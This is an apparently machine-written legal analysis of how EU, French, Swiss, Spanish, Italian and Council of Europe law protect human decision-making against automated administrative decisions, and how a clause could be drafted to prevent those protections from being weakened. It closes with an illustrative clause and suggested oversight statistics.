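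But human review was also part of why they found the directive valid. A scheme whose matches are mostly wrong would hardly be proportionate if nobody checked them. The CJEU had taken the same view in 2020, when La Quadrature du Net challenged French surveillance law. It required a person to re-examine each automated match in telecoms data. The relevant EU directive contained no such rule, so the requirement must have come from the Charter's proportionality test. An EU law that removed human review from passenger screening would therefore probably be invalid.

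### Does this extend to a benefits office?

The CJEU has required human involvement outside security screening at least once. *CJEU C-470/21 / Judgment*, a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), reproduces part of a 2024 ruling on online copyright enforcement. A court or independent body must give approval before a public authority pursuing a repeat offender can link the person's identity to the titles of the works they shared, and this review "cannot be entirely automated". The judges were concerned that the link could reveal precise details of someone's private life.

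In both cases, human review compensated for a serious intrusion into privacy. In the passenger case, the data were also unverified and the error rate was very high. These features are a better guide to which other cases the judgment covers than the label "security".

The simple income check in Version A of the housing-benefit example has hardly any of them. In SCHUFA, the CJEU accepted that a law may authorise fully automated decisions if people can obtain human intervention afterwards. So the Charter probably doesn't require an official to look at every such case in advance.

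Large-scale fraud scoring is much closer to passenger screening. The French family benefits fund, for example, scores its claimants whether or not anyone suspects them. If most of the claimants it selected had done nothing wrong, there would be a good argument that an official must find specific grounds before a payment stops. The fund could reply that it already holds the data to pay benefits, and that a check on a claim is less serious than a terrorism inquiry. Both points are fair, but the second may be less convincing when a family loses its income for three months.

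Version C, where the model revises its own rules, is harder to assess. The CJEU's textual reason does not apply, because the word "pre-determined" does not appear in Article 22. The argument about effective remedies still applies, because a judge reviewing a stopped benefit also needs to know the grounds. But that argument depends on the system being opaque, so an agency that kept every version of its model and could show which facts changed the result might satisfy a court. A model that an agency trained once and then froze is even less like the systems the judges described, because it cannot change its own criteria.

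### A ban on regression, for courts

In *Repubblika*, the CJEU came closest to a general rule against lowering existing protections. Under Malta's 1964 constitution, the prime minister chose judges with almost no restriction, and that system was still in place when Malta joined the EU. A 2016 reform added a committee to assess candidates and advise the prime minister. After a round of appointments in April 2019, the association Repubblika argued that the prime minister still had too much power.

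The judges reasoned from the EU treaty's rules on membership. A state that joins commits itself to the values in Article 2, including the rule of law, and must keep respecting them to enjoy the rights of membership. It therefore cannot change its laws in a way that reduces protection of the rule of law. In particular, it must prevent "any regression" in its laws on the organisation of justice by not adopting rules that would undermine judicial independence.

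Malta won, as the CJEU's *Press Release No 66/21* (2021) records. The 2016 committee had improved on the situation at accession, so there was no regression. The ruling leaves it unclear whether Malta could now abolish the committee. The court reasoned from the level of protection at accession, but it prohibited a "reduction" in general terms, which could cover the loss of a later improvement.

To apply *Repubblika* to public administration, a lawyer would have to show that replacing officials with software weakens the rule of law. The argument has some basis, since the rule of law is supposed to prevent arbitrary decisions, and an agency that cannot explain its decisions may well be acting arbitrarily. But the CJEU relied on Article 19 of the EU treaty, which gives the rule of law concrete form by requiring effective legal protection in the courts. No treaty article similarly requires human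 officials to make administrative decisions. If a tenant could still challenge the agency in an independent court with full information about the decision, *Repubblika* would probably not help her.

The principle of effective judicial protection could help if automation weakened the courts' own role. A state might, for example, forbid judges to examine the software behind a benefit decision, or let a program decide the appeal in place of a judge. Either measure would affect that protection directly. A program that its supplier or a ministry could change at any time would also be unlikely to meet the CJEU's standard of independence, which rules out indirect pressure as well as instructions.

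The ruling applies even less readily to the EU legislature. It covers only member states, and its reasoning depends on what a country accepts when it joins the EU, which has no equivalent for the EU itself. EU laws must respect the values in Article 2, on which the EU is founded, but they can do so without preserving every rule that once served those values, and *Repubblika* identifies no reference level for EU legislation. One could object that it would be odd to forbid 27 countries to reduce a protection that the EU may reduce for all of them at once. Even so, the Charter is the stronger basis for challenging an amendment to Article 22.

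### Legal guarantees in France

French constitutional law also limits repeals. In a 1986 decision on press ownership, the Conseil constitutionnel held that parliament may amend or repeal earlier laws whenever it likes, as long as it does not deprive constitutional requirements of their legal guarantees. Parliament had replaced rules on the concentration of newspapers with weaker ones. The judges struck down parts of the new law because the weaker rules could not effectively protect the diversity of the press.

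The Conseil constitutionnel had reasoned similarly about universities in January 1984. Parliament wanted to repeal a 1968 law that included protections for academics' independence. The Conseil refused to allow a complete repeal because the new law did not provide equivalent guarantees.

Under the Belgian standstill duty, courts compare a new law with the old one, whereas French courts compare the remaining protection with what the constitution requires. Suppose parliament stopped requiring agencies to disclose the weights in an algorithm, and required only a short explanation of the main reasons for a decision. A standstill duty would require the government to justify the reduction. The French doctrine would not, if the shorter explanation still satisfied the constitution.

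The Conseil came closer to a strict ban in October 1984, again in a case about newspapers. It held that a law may regulate a fundamental freedom only to make it more effective or to reconcile it with other constitutional rules. French lawyers called this the "ratchet effect", but the later, weaker formula has largely replaced it.

### Repealing the 2018 conditions one by one

The doctrine protects each of the 2018 conditions only as far as that condition serves a constitutional requirement. The table assumes that a bill deletes only one condition at a time and that Article 22 of the GDPR stays as it is. The results are estimates, because no court has ruled on such a bill.

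| Condition that parliament repeals | French constitution | Current EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that an algorithm made the decision | Fails if people have no other way to find out | Fails |
| Explanation on request | Fails if nothing replaces it; a shorter one could pass | Fails, though agencies could withhold the weights |
| Ban on deciding by a secret algorithm alone | Uncertain | Probably fails if people cannot contest the result |
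| Appeal that a person decides | Could pass if courts keep full powers of review | Fails |
| Judge's power to demand the algorithm's features | Fails | Fails |
| Exclusion of sensitive data | A narrow exception could pass | A narrow exception could pass |
| The authority's control over changes to the rules | Probably fails | Fails if nobody can explain the decision |

Of these conditions, the judge's power to examine how a program reached its result is the best protected from the legislature. Article 16 of the 1789 Declaration guarantees an effective remedy in court, and a judge who lacks that power cannot provide one. The passenger-data judgment similarly requires that the reviewing court be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them.

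The administrative appeal is the condition that most directly secures a human decision, but its constitutional basis is weaker. Article 16 protects access to a judge, and the Conseil has never held that people must also be able to appeal to an official. It might accept a repeal if going to court were quick and cheap. EU law protects the appeal better, because SCHUFA requires human intervention by the organisation that made the decision. If the EU removed that requirement, the French condition would become much easier to repeal.

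Letting an algorithm rewrite its own rules without approval would also revive the claim that the government had surrendered its power to make regulations. The Conseil constitutionnel rejected that claim in 2018 because the authority had to define the rules in advance. But the timing of a challenge could matter, because senators can raise any constitutional objection before a law takes effect, while a tenant who challenges it years later can rely only on constitutional rights and freedoms. She would probably have to argue that the system denied her an effective remedy.

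Sensitive data are different because the present French rule is stricter than the GDPR. Parliament could probably let a program decide a disability supplement based on a medical grade a doctor had already assigned, if the exception served a substantial public interest and had strong safeguards. Under the same 2018 decision, public bodies may use personal data only for a reason of general interest and in a proportionate way, so repealing the rule completely would be much riskier than adding such an exception.

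Parliament could also try to delete the conditions and leave the government to write new ones by decree. Another part of the 2018 decision suggests this could fail. The bill had copied a phrase from the GDPR that allowed the processing of criminal records "under the control of official authority". The Conseil struck out the phrase because parliament had not determined who could process the records or for what purposes. The constitution requires parliament itself to set the fundamental guarantees for civil liberties, and the judges thought such processing affected those guarantees because of its scale and sensitivity.

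A bill repealing all seven conditions at once would almost certainly fail, but repealing them gradually over ten years might get much further. One law could shorten the explanation, the next could allow health data for two benefits, and a third could restrict appeals in small cases. Each time, the judges would ask whether the remaining guarantees were adequate, and the doctrine does not require them to consider the combined effect of the earlier losses.

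The Conseil reviews statutes against the constitution, but mainly leaves the ordinary and administrative courts to check them against EU law. It applies EU law only when a statute meant to adapt French rules to an EU regulation is manifestly incompatible with that regulation. It also does not review French provisions that merely carry out precise and unconditional EU rules, unless they conflict with a principle inherent in France's constitutional identity.

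That last limit has not mattered so far, because Article 22 lets each state decide whether to authorise automated decisions, and the Conseil can review that choice. If a future EU regulation directly ordered public authorities to decide certain cases by machine, France would have no choice for the Conseil to review. The Conseil could object only if it held that human decision-making was part of France's constitutional identity, which it has never done.

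### Two treaties that are not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has two relevant treaties. Its 1981 data protection treaty, Convention 108, contains no right concerning automated decisions. A 2018 protocol modernises it, and lawyers call the new version Convention 108+. Article 9 of the new version gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless their views are taken into consideration. They may also ask for the reasoning behind the processing.

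Article 9 of Convention 108+ is weaker than the GDPR in one respect, because it does not expressly require a human to consider the person's views. It also exempts decisions authorised by a law that provides suitable safeguards, and this is the exception public authorities use most. The Convention would therefore prevent a state from abolishing safeguards altogether, but would not clearly require the human intervention that the CJEU read into the GDPR.

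The modernised convention needs 38 ratifications to take effect. Moldova's, on 15 May 2026, was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). If four more states ratify, the convention would take effect, but only among the states that have ratified it, according to another Council of Europe document. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* lists France, Germany, Italy and Finland as having ratified. Sweden, Belgium and the Netherlands have only signed. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Norway have declared that they will apply the protocol provisionally.

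The second treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024. It requires states to provide adequate transparency and oversight, and to give people effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects their human rights. People must also get enough information to contest decisions that rely substantially on AI. The treaty does not give them a right to a human decision, and its general wording lets governments choose from a wide range of safeguards.

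The Council of Europe's AI convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, with entries up to June 2026, lists 21 signatories and one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification, by the EU, on 15 May. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

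The United Kingdom has signed both treaties but ratified neither, so neither could have stopped it from replacing its version of Article 22 in February 2026.

The AI convention has one advantage over Convention 108+ as a limit on the EU. Once in force, an international agreement that the EU has concluded binds its institutions and ranks above its regulations. The EU legislature could not then amend the AI Act in a way that breached the convention. But the convention is so loosely worded that lawmakers could weaken the Act considerably without breaching it. The EU has also declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so it relies on the same law that the convention might protect to show that it complies.

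## How could a guarantee against weakening be written?

Campaigners in Switzerland and legal scholars in Spain and Italy have proposed ways to protect human decision-making from an ordinary parliamentary majority. The campaigners wanted a new constitutional right, while the scholars would bar machines from exercising certain public powers. Unlike the Belgian standstill duty, neither proposal requires new law to be compared with old, so a drafter who wants to forbid reductions in protection would have to add such a requirement.

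### Swiss votes on digital integrity

Swiss cantons have their own constitutions, and their voters can propose amendments. In August 2024, campaigners in Zürich submitted signatures for a fundamental right to "digital integrity", from which they derived six more specific rights, including a right not to be judged by a machine. In its *Beschluss des Kantonsrates über die kantonale Volksinitiative* (2024), the canton's government (the Regierungsrat) took this right to cover only decisions that affect someone's fundamental rights and that no human assesses, so using machines to support human decisions would have stayed lawful.

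The government recommended rejecting the initiative, arguing that existing rights were sufficient and that a planned public register of algorithmic systems was already laying the foundations for the proposed one. That answer is weak, because a tenant can learn from a register that a program stops benefits, but the register doesn't give her a person to decide her case. The government's better argument was that limiting automation and keeping several channels of communication open would add considerable costs.

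According to Kantonsrat Zürich, a committee of the cantonal parliament unanimously opposed the initiative, but its majority included some of the demands in a counter-proposal. Voters rejected both texts on 30 November 2025 (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse*, 2025). They had to accept or reject all six rights together, so it is hard to know what they thought of this one.

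A year earlier, voters in Neuchâtel had accepted a similar amendment by 40,817 votes to 3,789, according to the Conseil d'État de Neuchâtel. The new Article 10a guarantees digital integrity, including a right to an offline life, according to the decree of the Grand Conseil de Neuchâtel. The État de Neuchâtel (2024) explained in a leaflet for voters that people must be able to speak to a real person in the administration. But the article does not mention decisions. Providing a clerk who can only read out what the program decided would arguably satisfy it, so a drafter who wants humans to make the decisions has to write that requirement into the text.

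### The reserve of humanity

Juli Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law in Barcelona, brought the phrase "reserve of humanity" into the Spanish debate on AI in 2019. Ponce Solé (2024) defines it as a human decision to exclude AI from certain areas because its use there would not fit the rule of law. He compares it with the rules that reserve some public powers for career civil servants, whose protected status helps them resist political pressure and private lobbies. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar concern, as they fear a state without officials who can refuse.

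Ponce Solé would reserve discretionary decisions for people. A machine could decide alone where the law leaves no choice, and it could help an official exercise discretion. His reasons differ for the two main kinds of program. Hand-written rules fix the result before anyone has seen the case, but the law grants discretion so that an authority can respond to the case. English lawyers call this "fettering" discretion. Ponce Solé found a Spanish parallel in a 2015 judgment on medicine prices. The statute gave the authority discretion to review certain prices, but the government's decree turned the review into automatic arithmetic based on a single parameter, and the Supreme Court annulled that part.

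In *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos*, Ponce Solé (2025) argues against systems that learn from data on the grounds that machines have no empathy and cannot make abductive inferences, which means guessing the best explanation for incomplete facts. The point about abduction is less convincing now, since an AI agent that works out why software crashes is doing something very similar. More generally, a guarantee based on what machines cannot do gets weaker as models improve. Ponce Solé limits his conclusion to the current state of the technology. His other reasons should last longer. He thinks people are entitled to have a human consider and answer their arguments, and to receive reasons they can understand.

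Some lawyers reject the doctrine. Covilla, in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, finds that the rules of the EU, the United States and Spain do not prohibit AI in discretionary decisions. He would allow it where the discretion involves correlations, with duties of care and reason-giving adapted to how a decision affects people. His reading of EU law is largely right, because Article 22 of the GDPR does not distinguish between discretionary and other decisions, but that does not settle whether a legislature should reserve discretion for people.

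In the Italian version, Giovanni Gallone, a judge at Italy's highest administrative court, bases the reserve on human dignity and ranks it above ordinary statutes, according to De Luca's (2023) review of his book, *Riserva di umanità e funzioni amministrative*. In a later article, *Riserva di umanità, intelligenza artificiale e funzione giurisdizionale alla luce dell’IA Act* (2024), Gallone sees such a reserve emerging in court proceedings too. Rossa's *Note sul principio di non esclusività algoritmica* links the idea to the Italian courts' principle that an algorithm may not decide alone.

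If the Italian constitutional court accepted Gallone's ranking, parliament could not end the reserve by repealing Article 14 of its AI law. But the court would first have to explain why a subtraction done by a program offends a tenant's dignity when the same subtraction done by a clerk does not. The dignity argument is stronger in hardship cases, where the tenant wants someone to understand her situation.

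Spain's government included a mild form of the idea in its 2021 Charter of Digital Rights. The passage Ponce Solé quotes reserves discretionary decisions for people unless a rule provides for automated ones with adequate guarantees. The charter is not binding, according to the Centro Europeo del Consumidor en España's *España adopta la Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2021). Even if it were, it would hardly restrain a legislature, which could use the exception to allow automated decisions. Ponce Solé would like Spain's general law on public administration to reserve discretionary decisions for people. That would make the rule enforceable, but a later parliament could delete it by an ordinary vote.

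### Which decisions, and which powers

A guarantee could protect all decisions that involve discretion, or all those that need an individual assessment, as in Finland. Barcelona's port authority uses a more practical test. Ponce Solé reports that the authority lets a program decide applications only on published, objective criteria and on facts the applicant can know, so that people could predict the result before applying. Under this test, a program could apply an income ceiling but not a secret risk score.

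A clause meant only to prevent weakening can protect whatever rights to a human decision a country already has, so its drafter does not have to choose among these tests. This makes the clause easier to agree on, but it binds the countries with the strongest rights most. Finland would have to keep its free human review, while Sweden would have little of its own to preserve.

Specifying what the official must contribute is harder. If the clause only requires an official to make the decision, an agency can comply by printing a name at the bottom of each letter. The usual reply is that the clause should also protect reviewers' authority, information, competence and time. This would address the case of the official who has 47 seconds per file and so cannot realistically reach a different result.

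A clause that protects only reviewers' abilities fails in other cases, though. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants were free to ignore the biased model and often did, yet its bias still affected their choices. The clause would not cover that influence, and it would also allow the kind of oversight the AI Act permits, in which a trained person could stop the system at any time but never opens 9,900 of the 10,000 files. The clause therefore has to protect both the duty to decide a case and the means to decide it differently from the machine, although even that cannot ensure good judgment.

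### The reference level

Environmental non-regression offers a model for setting the baseline against which weakening is judged. The Belgian court compared the postponed car ban with the latest adopted rule, whether or not anyone had applied it. For human decisions, a drafter should also include actual practice in the baseline, because officials can stop reading files without any change in the law.

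A reference level that moves with each new law permits slow erosion. Suppose officials decide 100,000 claims a year and each new law transfers a tenth of their remaining cases to a program. A court might find that no single step is significant, yet after seven such laws officials would decide fewer than 48,000. Setting the reference level at a fixed date prevents this but leaves later improvements unprotected. The drafter could let every improvement raise the level permanently, but a government may then hesitate to try a generous rule that it can never withdraw.

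Fixing the level also risks preserving empty review. If ten officials were clicking through 6,000 refusals a week on the chosen date, a strict clause would force the agency to continue the practice. The agency should be allowed to have them read 900 files properly instead, provided that a law authorises it to automate the rest and the tenants in those cases can still get a person to decide. A minister could abuse this flexibility by claiming that a yearly audit is as good as an official who answers letters, so any replacement should protect the same people in their own cases.

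The clause must also specify whether it protects the time spent on each file or the total number of officials. If refusals double and the agency hires nobody, each official has half as much time per file, even though the agency has cut nothing. A court could reasonably treat the failure to hire as a reduction, but it would then be supervising the agency's budget.

### Reasons, proof and remedies

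A guarantee with no exceptions could keep officials in charge of decisions that a program makes more accurately. In the earlier calculation, a program made 100 errors in 10,000 claims, and human review raised the total to 515. A clause that forced an agency to accept those extra errors would be hard to defend. The agency should be able to justify automation with evidence of accuracy, but only if officials have decided a sample of the same cases without seeing the program's answers. It should also report wrongful refusals separately from wrongful payments, and give results for groups such as single parents.

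Saving money is a weaker reason. Even the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, which wanted voters to reject the initiative, accepted this in discussing the right to an offline life. Under Swiss law, a restriction of a fundamental right must have a legal basis, serve a public interest and be proportionate, and the government thought that the state's purely financial interests usually carry little weight. A clause could still let an authority rely on cost together with another reason, for example when a shortage of officials means that tenants wait eight months for a decision.

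The authority should have to prove its case, since it holds the logs, error rates and staffing figures, while a tenant has only one letter. In Brussels, the government lost partly because it could not show that poorer households mostly owned the oldest cars. The claimants might well have lost if they had needed to prove the opposite.

Associations should be able to sue, not only the people affected, because those people often don't know that a program decided their case. Someone must also be able to go to court before an agency sends out its first automated decision, because an agency that has dismissed its officials cannot quickly get them back.

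A court that finds an unjustified reduction needs a remedy for the decisions already made. If it annuls 10,000 refusals and each new decision takes an official 20 minutes, ten officials who each have 30 hours a week for the work will need about eleven weeks. The court could order the agency to keep paying the tenants during that time. If the program granted a benefit, the recipient should be able to keep it.

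### Where to put the clause

The type of law that contains a guarantee determines how it is adopted, how it can be removed, and which lawmakers must obey it.

| Vehicle | How hard to pass | How hard to undo | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A Commission proposal, then agreement between Parliament and the Council | The same procedure | National parliaments and authorities, but not the EU legislature |
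| AI Act | As for the GDPR | The same, and the Commission can remove listed uses under strict conditions | As for the GDPR, and only for AI systems |
| National statute | Usually a simple majority | Usually a simple majority | Authorities, but not a later parliament |
| National constitution | In France, identical votes in both chambers, then a referendum or a three-fifths majority | The same procedure | Parliament and authorities, but not the EU legislature |
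| EU treaties or Charter | All member states must agree and ratify | The same procedure | The EU legislature, and member states when they apply EU law |
| Council of Europe treaty | Negotiation, then enough ratifications | One state can usually withdraw by giving notice | States that have ratified it |

The weakness of the Council of Europe's treaties is that leaving one is much easier than getting enough countries to join. Convention 108+ still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force, whereas a single government that has lost interest can withdraw its own country from a treaty.

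A national constitution seems the most realistic place for a strong clause. It could protect national rules that go further than the GDPR, but it could not stop the EU from amending Article 22. Only a change to the EU treaties or the Charter could do that, and governments that want to automate more would have to agree to it.

### An illustrative clause

The following text is an illustration that no legislature has adopted. It combines rights that exist in European and national law with the Belgian standstill duty and the usual tests for meaningful human involvement.

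1. This clause protects every right to have a person decide, or decide again, an individual administrative matter. It also protects every rule that forbids an authority to decide such a matter by machine alone.
2. It protects the authority, information, competence and time that officials need to reach a different result from a machine's.
3. No law or administrative practice may significantly reduce this protection below the level that adopted law or actual practice, whichever was higher, had reached on [date]. Courts must consider successive reductions together.
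4. A reduction is lawful only if a statute provides for it and the authority proves, with published evidence, that the same people receive equivalent protection or that an important public interest requires it. Saving money is not sufficient by itself.
5. Anyone affected, and any association that defends their interests, may ask a court to suspend or annul a reduction. People who lost a human decision because of it may obtain one.

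Courts could interpret "significantly" and "equivalent" in many ways. A drafter could replace these words with percentages, but an agency could then plan its cuts to stop just short of the limit.

### Four changes tested against it

Suppose the date in paragraph 3 is 1 January 2025, and the clause has a high enough rank to bind whoever made the change.

The clause protects rights, so a court would have to examine the new opening of the Commission's text on Article 22, which replaces a right with a conditional permission. The court might not find a significant reduction, because the opening by itself forbids the same decisions as before. It could more easily classify the wider contract exception as a reduction, and the Commission had no impact assessment to justify that exception.

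However, the clause covers only "administrative" matters. A municipal housing company that refuses to let a flat may be acting under private law, like any other landlord, and then the clause would not apply. The Council's version moved the sentence on contracts into a recital, so a court could not tell whether protection had fallen until other judges had used the recital to interpret the article.

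**The United Kingdom's Act** is the clearest breach. Most public bodies no longer need a law authorising them to decide by machine, so the Act removed a prohibition that paragraph 1 would protect. The government could reply that everyone can still obtain human intervention and that the Act now guarantees this more plainly. But that protection is equivalent only for the 50 tenants who object, out of 10,000.

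The Act also lets ministers define meaningful human involvement by regulation, and the clause does not specify whether creating a power to weaken a right already counts as reducing that right. A court might wait until a minister uses the power before deciding. The assumption about the clause's rank also matters, because the United Kingdom has no codified constitution above its Acts of Parliament. If the clause had been in an earlier Act, Parliament could have repealed it in 2025 along with Article 22.

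The AI Act's oversight duties were adopted law on 1 January 2025, although they did not yet apply, so postponing them counts as a reduction under paragraph 3. If the clause had used a date in 2023, it would not have covered them. Paragraph 2 protects the competence and authority of officials, so the agencies' duty to assign trained overseers is relevant even though nobody has an individual right to it.

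The delay in the technical standards is a better reason to give suppliers more time than to give agencies more time, so a court could uphold the extension for suppliers and annul it for agencies. It could also decide that sixteen months is too short to be significant. The clause gives no guidance on how long a temporary reduction may last.

Suppose an agency moves from version A to version C by replacing its income check with a model that stops housing benefit by itself and revises its own rules. No statute changes, and because no official saw decisions before they took effect under version A either, the number of human decisions stays at zero. A clause that protected only the presence of an official would therefore not apply to the change.

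Paragraph 2 gives the tenant an argument, because the clause protects information that the reviewing official may lose under version C. Under version A, the official could compare two figures and correct a mistake, but under version C the official may be unable to find out which rules the model used that day, and so be unable to judge whether they were wrong. If the agency stores every version of the model and can reconstruct each decision for the reviewer, it is much less clear whether the tenant's argument succeeds.

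Version C might also be more accurate, perhaps because it excludes one-off payments that the income check wrongly counted as regular income. The agency could then argue that fewer tenants lose their benefit by mistake, but the clause leaves open whether that makes up for a decision that is harder to contest. Judges would probably disagree about this, and a legislature may do better to decide it openly for each type of benefit than to leave it to a general clause.

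### What individual rights miss

All five paragraphs concern decisions about individuals, but a ministry can also use a system to choose policy. *The Tale of Two Automated States*, a chapter that discusses city planning with computer models such as Barcelona's "digital twin", examines how administrative law can regulate policy-making by data-driven optimisation. If a model recommends an income ceiling and the minister adopts it without understanding why, an official may still apply the ceiling carefully to each tenant, and no tenant will have lost the right to a human decision.

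The EU's limits on delegating power could help. According to Ponce Solé, the European Ombudsman warned the Commission in 2024 that using more powerful AI may amount to delegating power to the AI. Under EU case law, the institutions may delegate clearly defined executive powers that they can strictly review, but not a wide discretion to make policy. Judges developed that rule for agencies and other bodies, so applying it to software would extend it. A minister who formally signs the AI's proposal would also deny having delegated anything.

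Staff cuts could also weaken the guarantee. An agency could reduce its 200 caseworkers to ten while keeping a full legal right of review. If only one refused tenant in a hundred asks for a review, ten officials can handle every request. But the agency would then depend on its automated system and the company that supplies it. If the system failed, and there were 6,000 refusals a week at 20 minutes per file, the ten officials could decide only 15% of them.

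The agency can reach that point without dismissing anyone. Ponce Solé notes that Spanish public bodies will soon face mass retirements, and an agency can leave the posts empty. The retiring staff are also the ones who learned to decide claims before the software arrived. Their successors may have the legal authority to overrule a model but no experience of working out a claim from the documents.

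A human-authority floor, a legally guaranteed minimum of public decisions and powers that stay with people, would address these losses more directly. It could require people to set the rules for eligibility, approve every change to a model and keep the power to halt it. It could also require each agency to keep enough trained staff to decide a fixed share of its cases unaided. That would cost money even in years when the system works perfectly, much as a hospital pays for a generator it rarely uses. The share should depend on the harm a breakdown would cause, with a higher share for housing benefit than for parking permits.

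### Figures an authority could publish

Courts and voters cannot detect a reduction in practice without figures from before and after it. An authority could publish the following four figures every year for each system it uses.

| Figure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions no human weighed | Decisions that took effect before an official examined the evidence, divided by all decisions | Officials may open files only so that they count |
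| Override rate | Results that officials changed, divided by results they reviewed, with refusals and approvals separate | A low rate may come from a good system or from rushed officials |
| Minutes per file | The median time for results that officials confirmed, and separately for those they changed | A file left open over lunch looks like careful reading |
| Staff able to decide without the system | Officials who pass a yearly test on complete files with the system switched off | The agency may set an easy test |

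The override rate and the median time per file are much more useful together. An override rate of 2% suggests that officials mostly agree with the system after looking properly if they spend a median of 25 minutes per file, but that they don't look if the median is 30 seconds.

The definition of a weighed decision needs care. If the agency in the earlier example has its ten officials read 900 of the 6,000 refusals and automates the rest, it should report that no human weighed 85% of them. If the same officials instead just click through all 6,000, the agency would like to report 0%, which would make it look better even though its officials had done less real review. To prevent this, an outside auditor could plant known errors in some files and publish how many the officials catch.

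Managers should not turn the figures into targets. An official who must overrule 5% of results will do so whether or not those results are wrong. Authorities could publish the figures in a register like the one Zürich plans for algorithmic systems, which is meant to be public and to explain how authorities check the quality of their systems. The first year's figures would also give a court the record of actual practice that paragraph 3 of the illustrative clause requires, so an authority should collect them before it introduces a new system.
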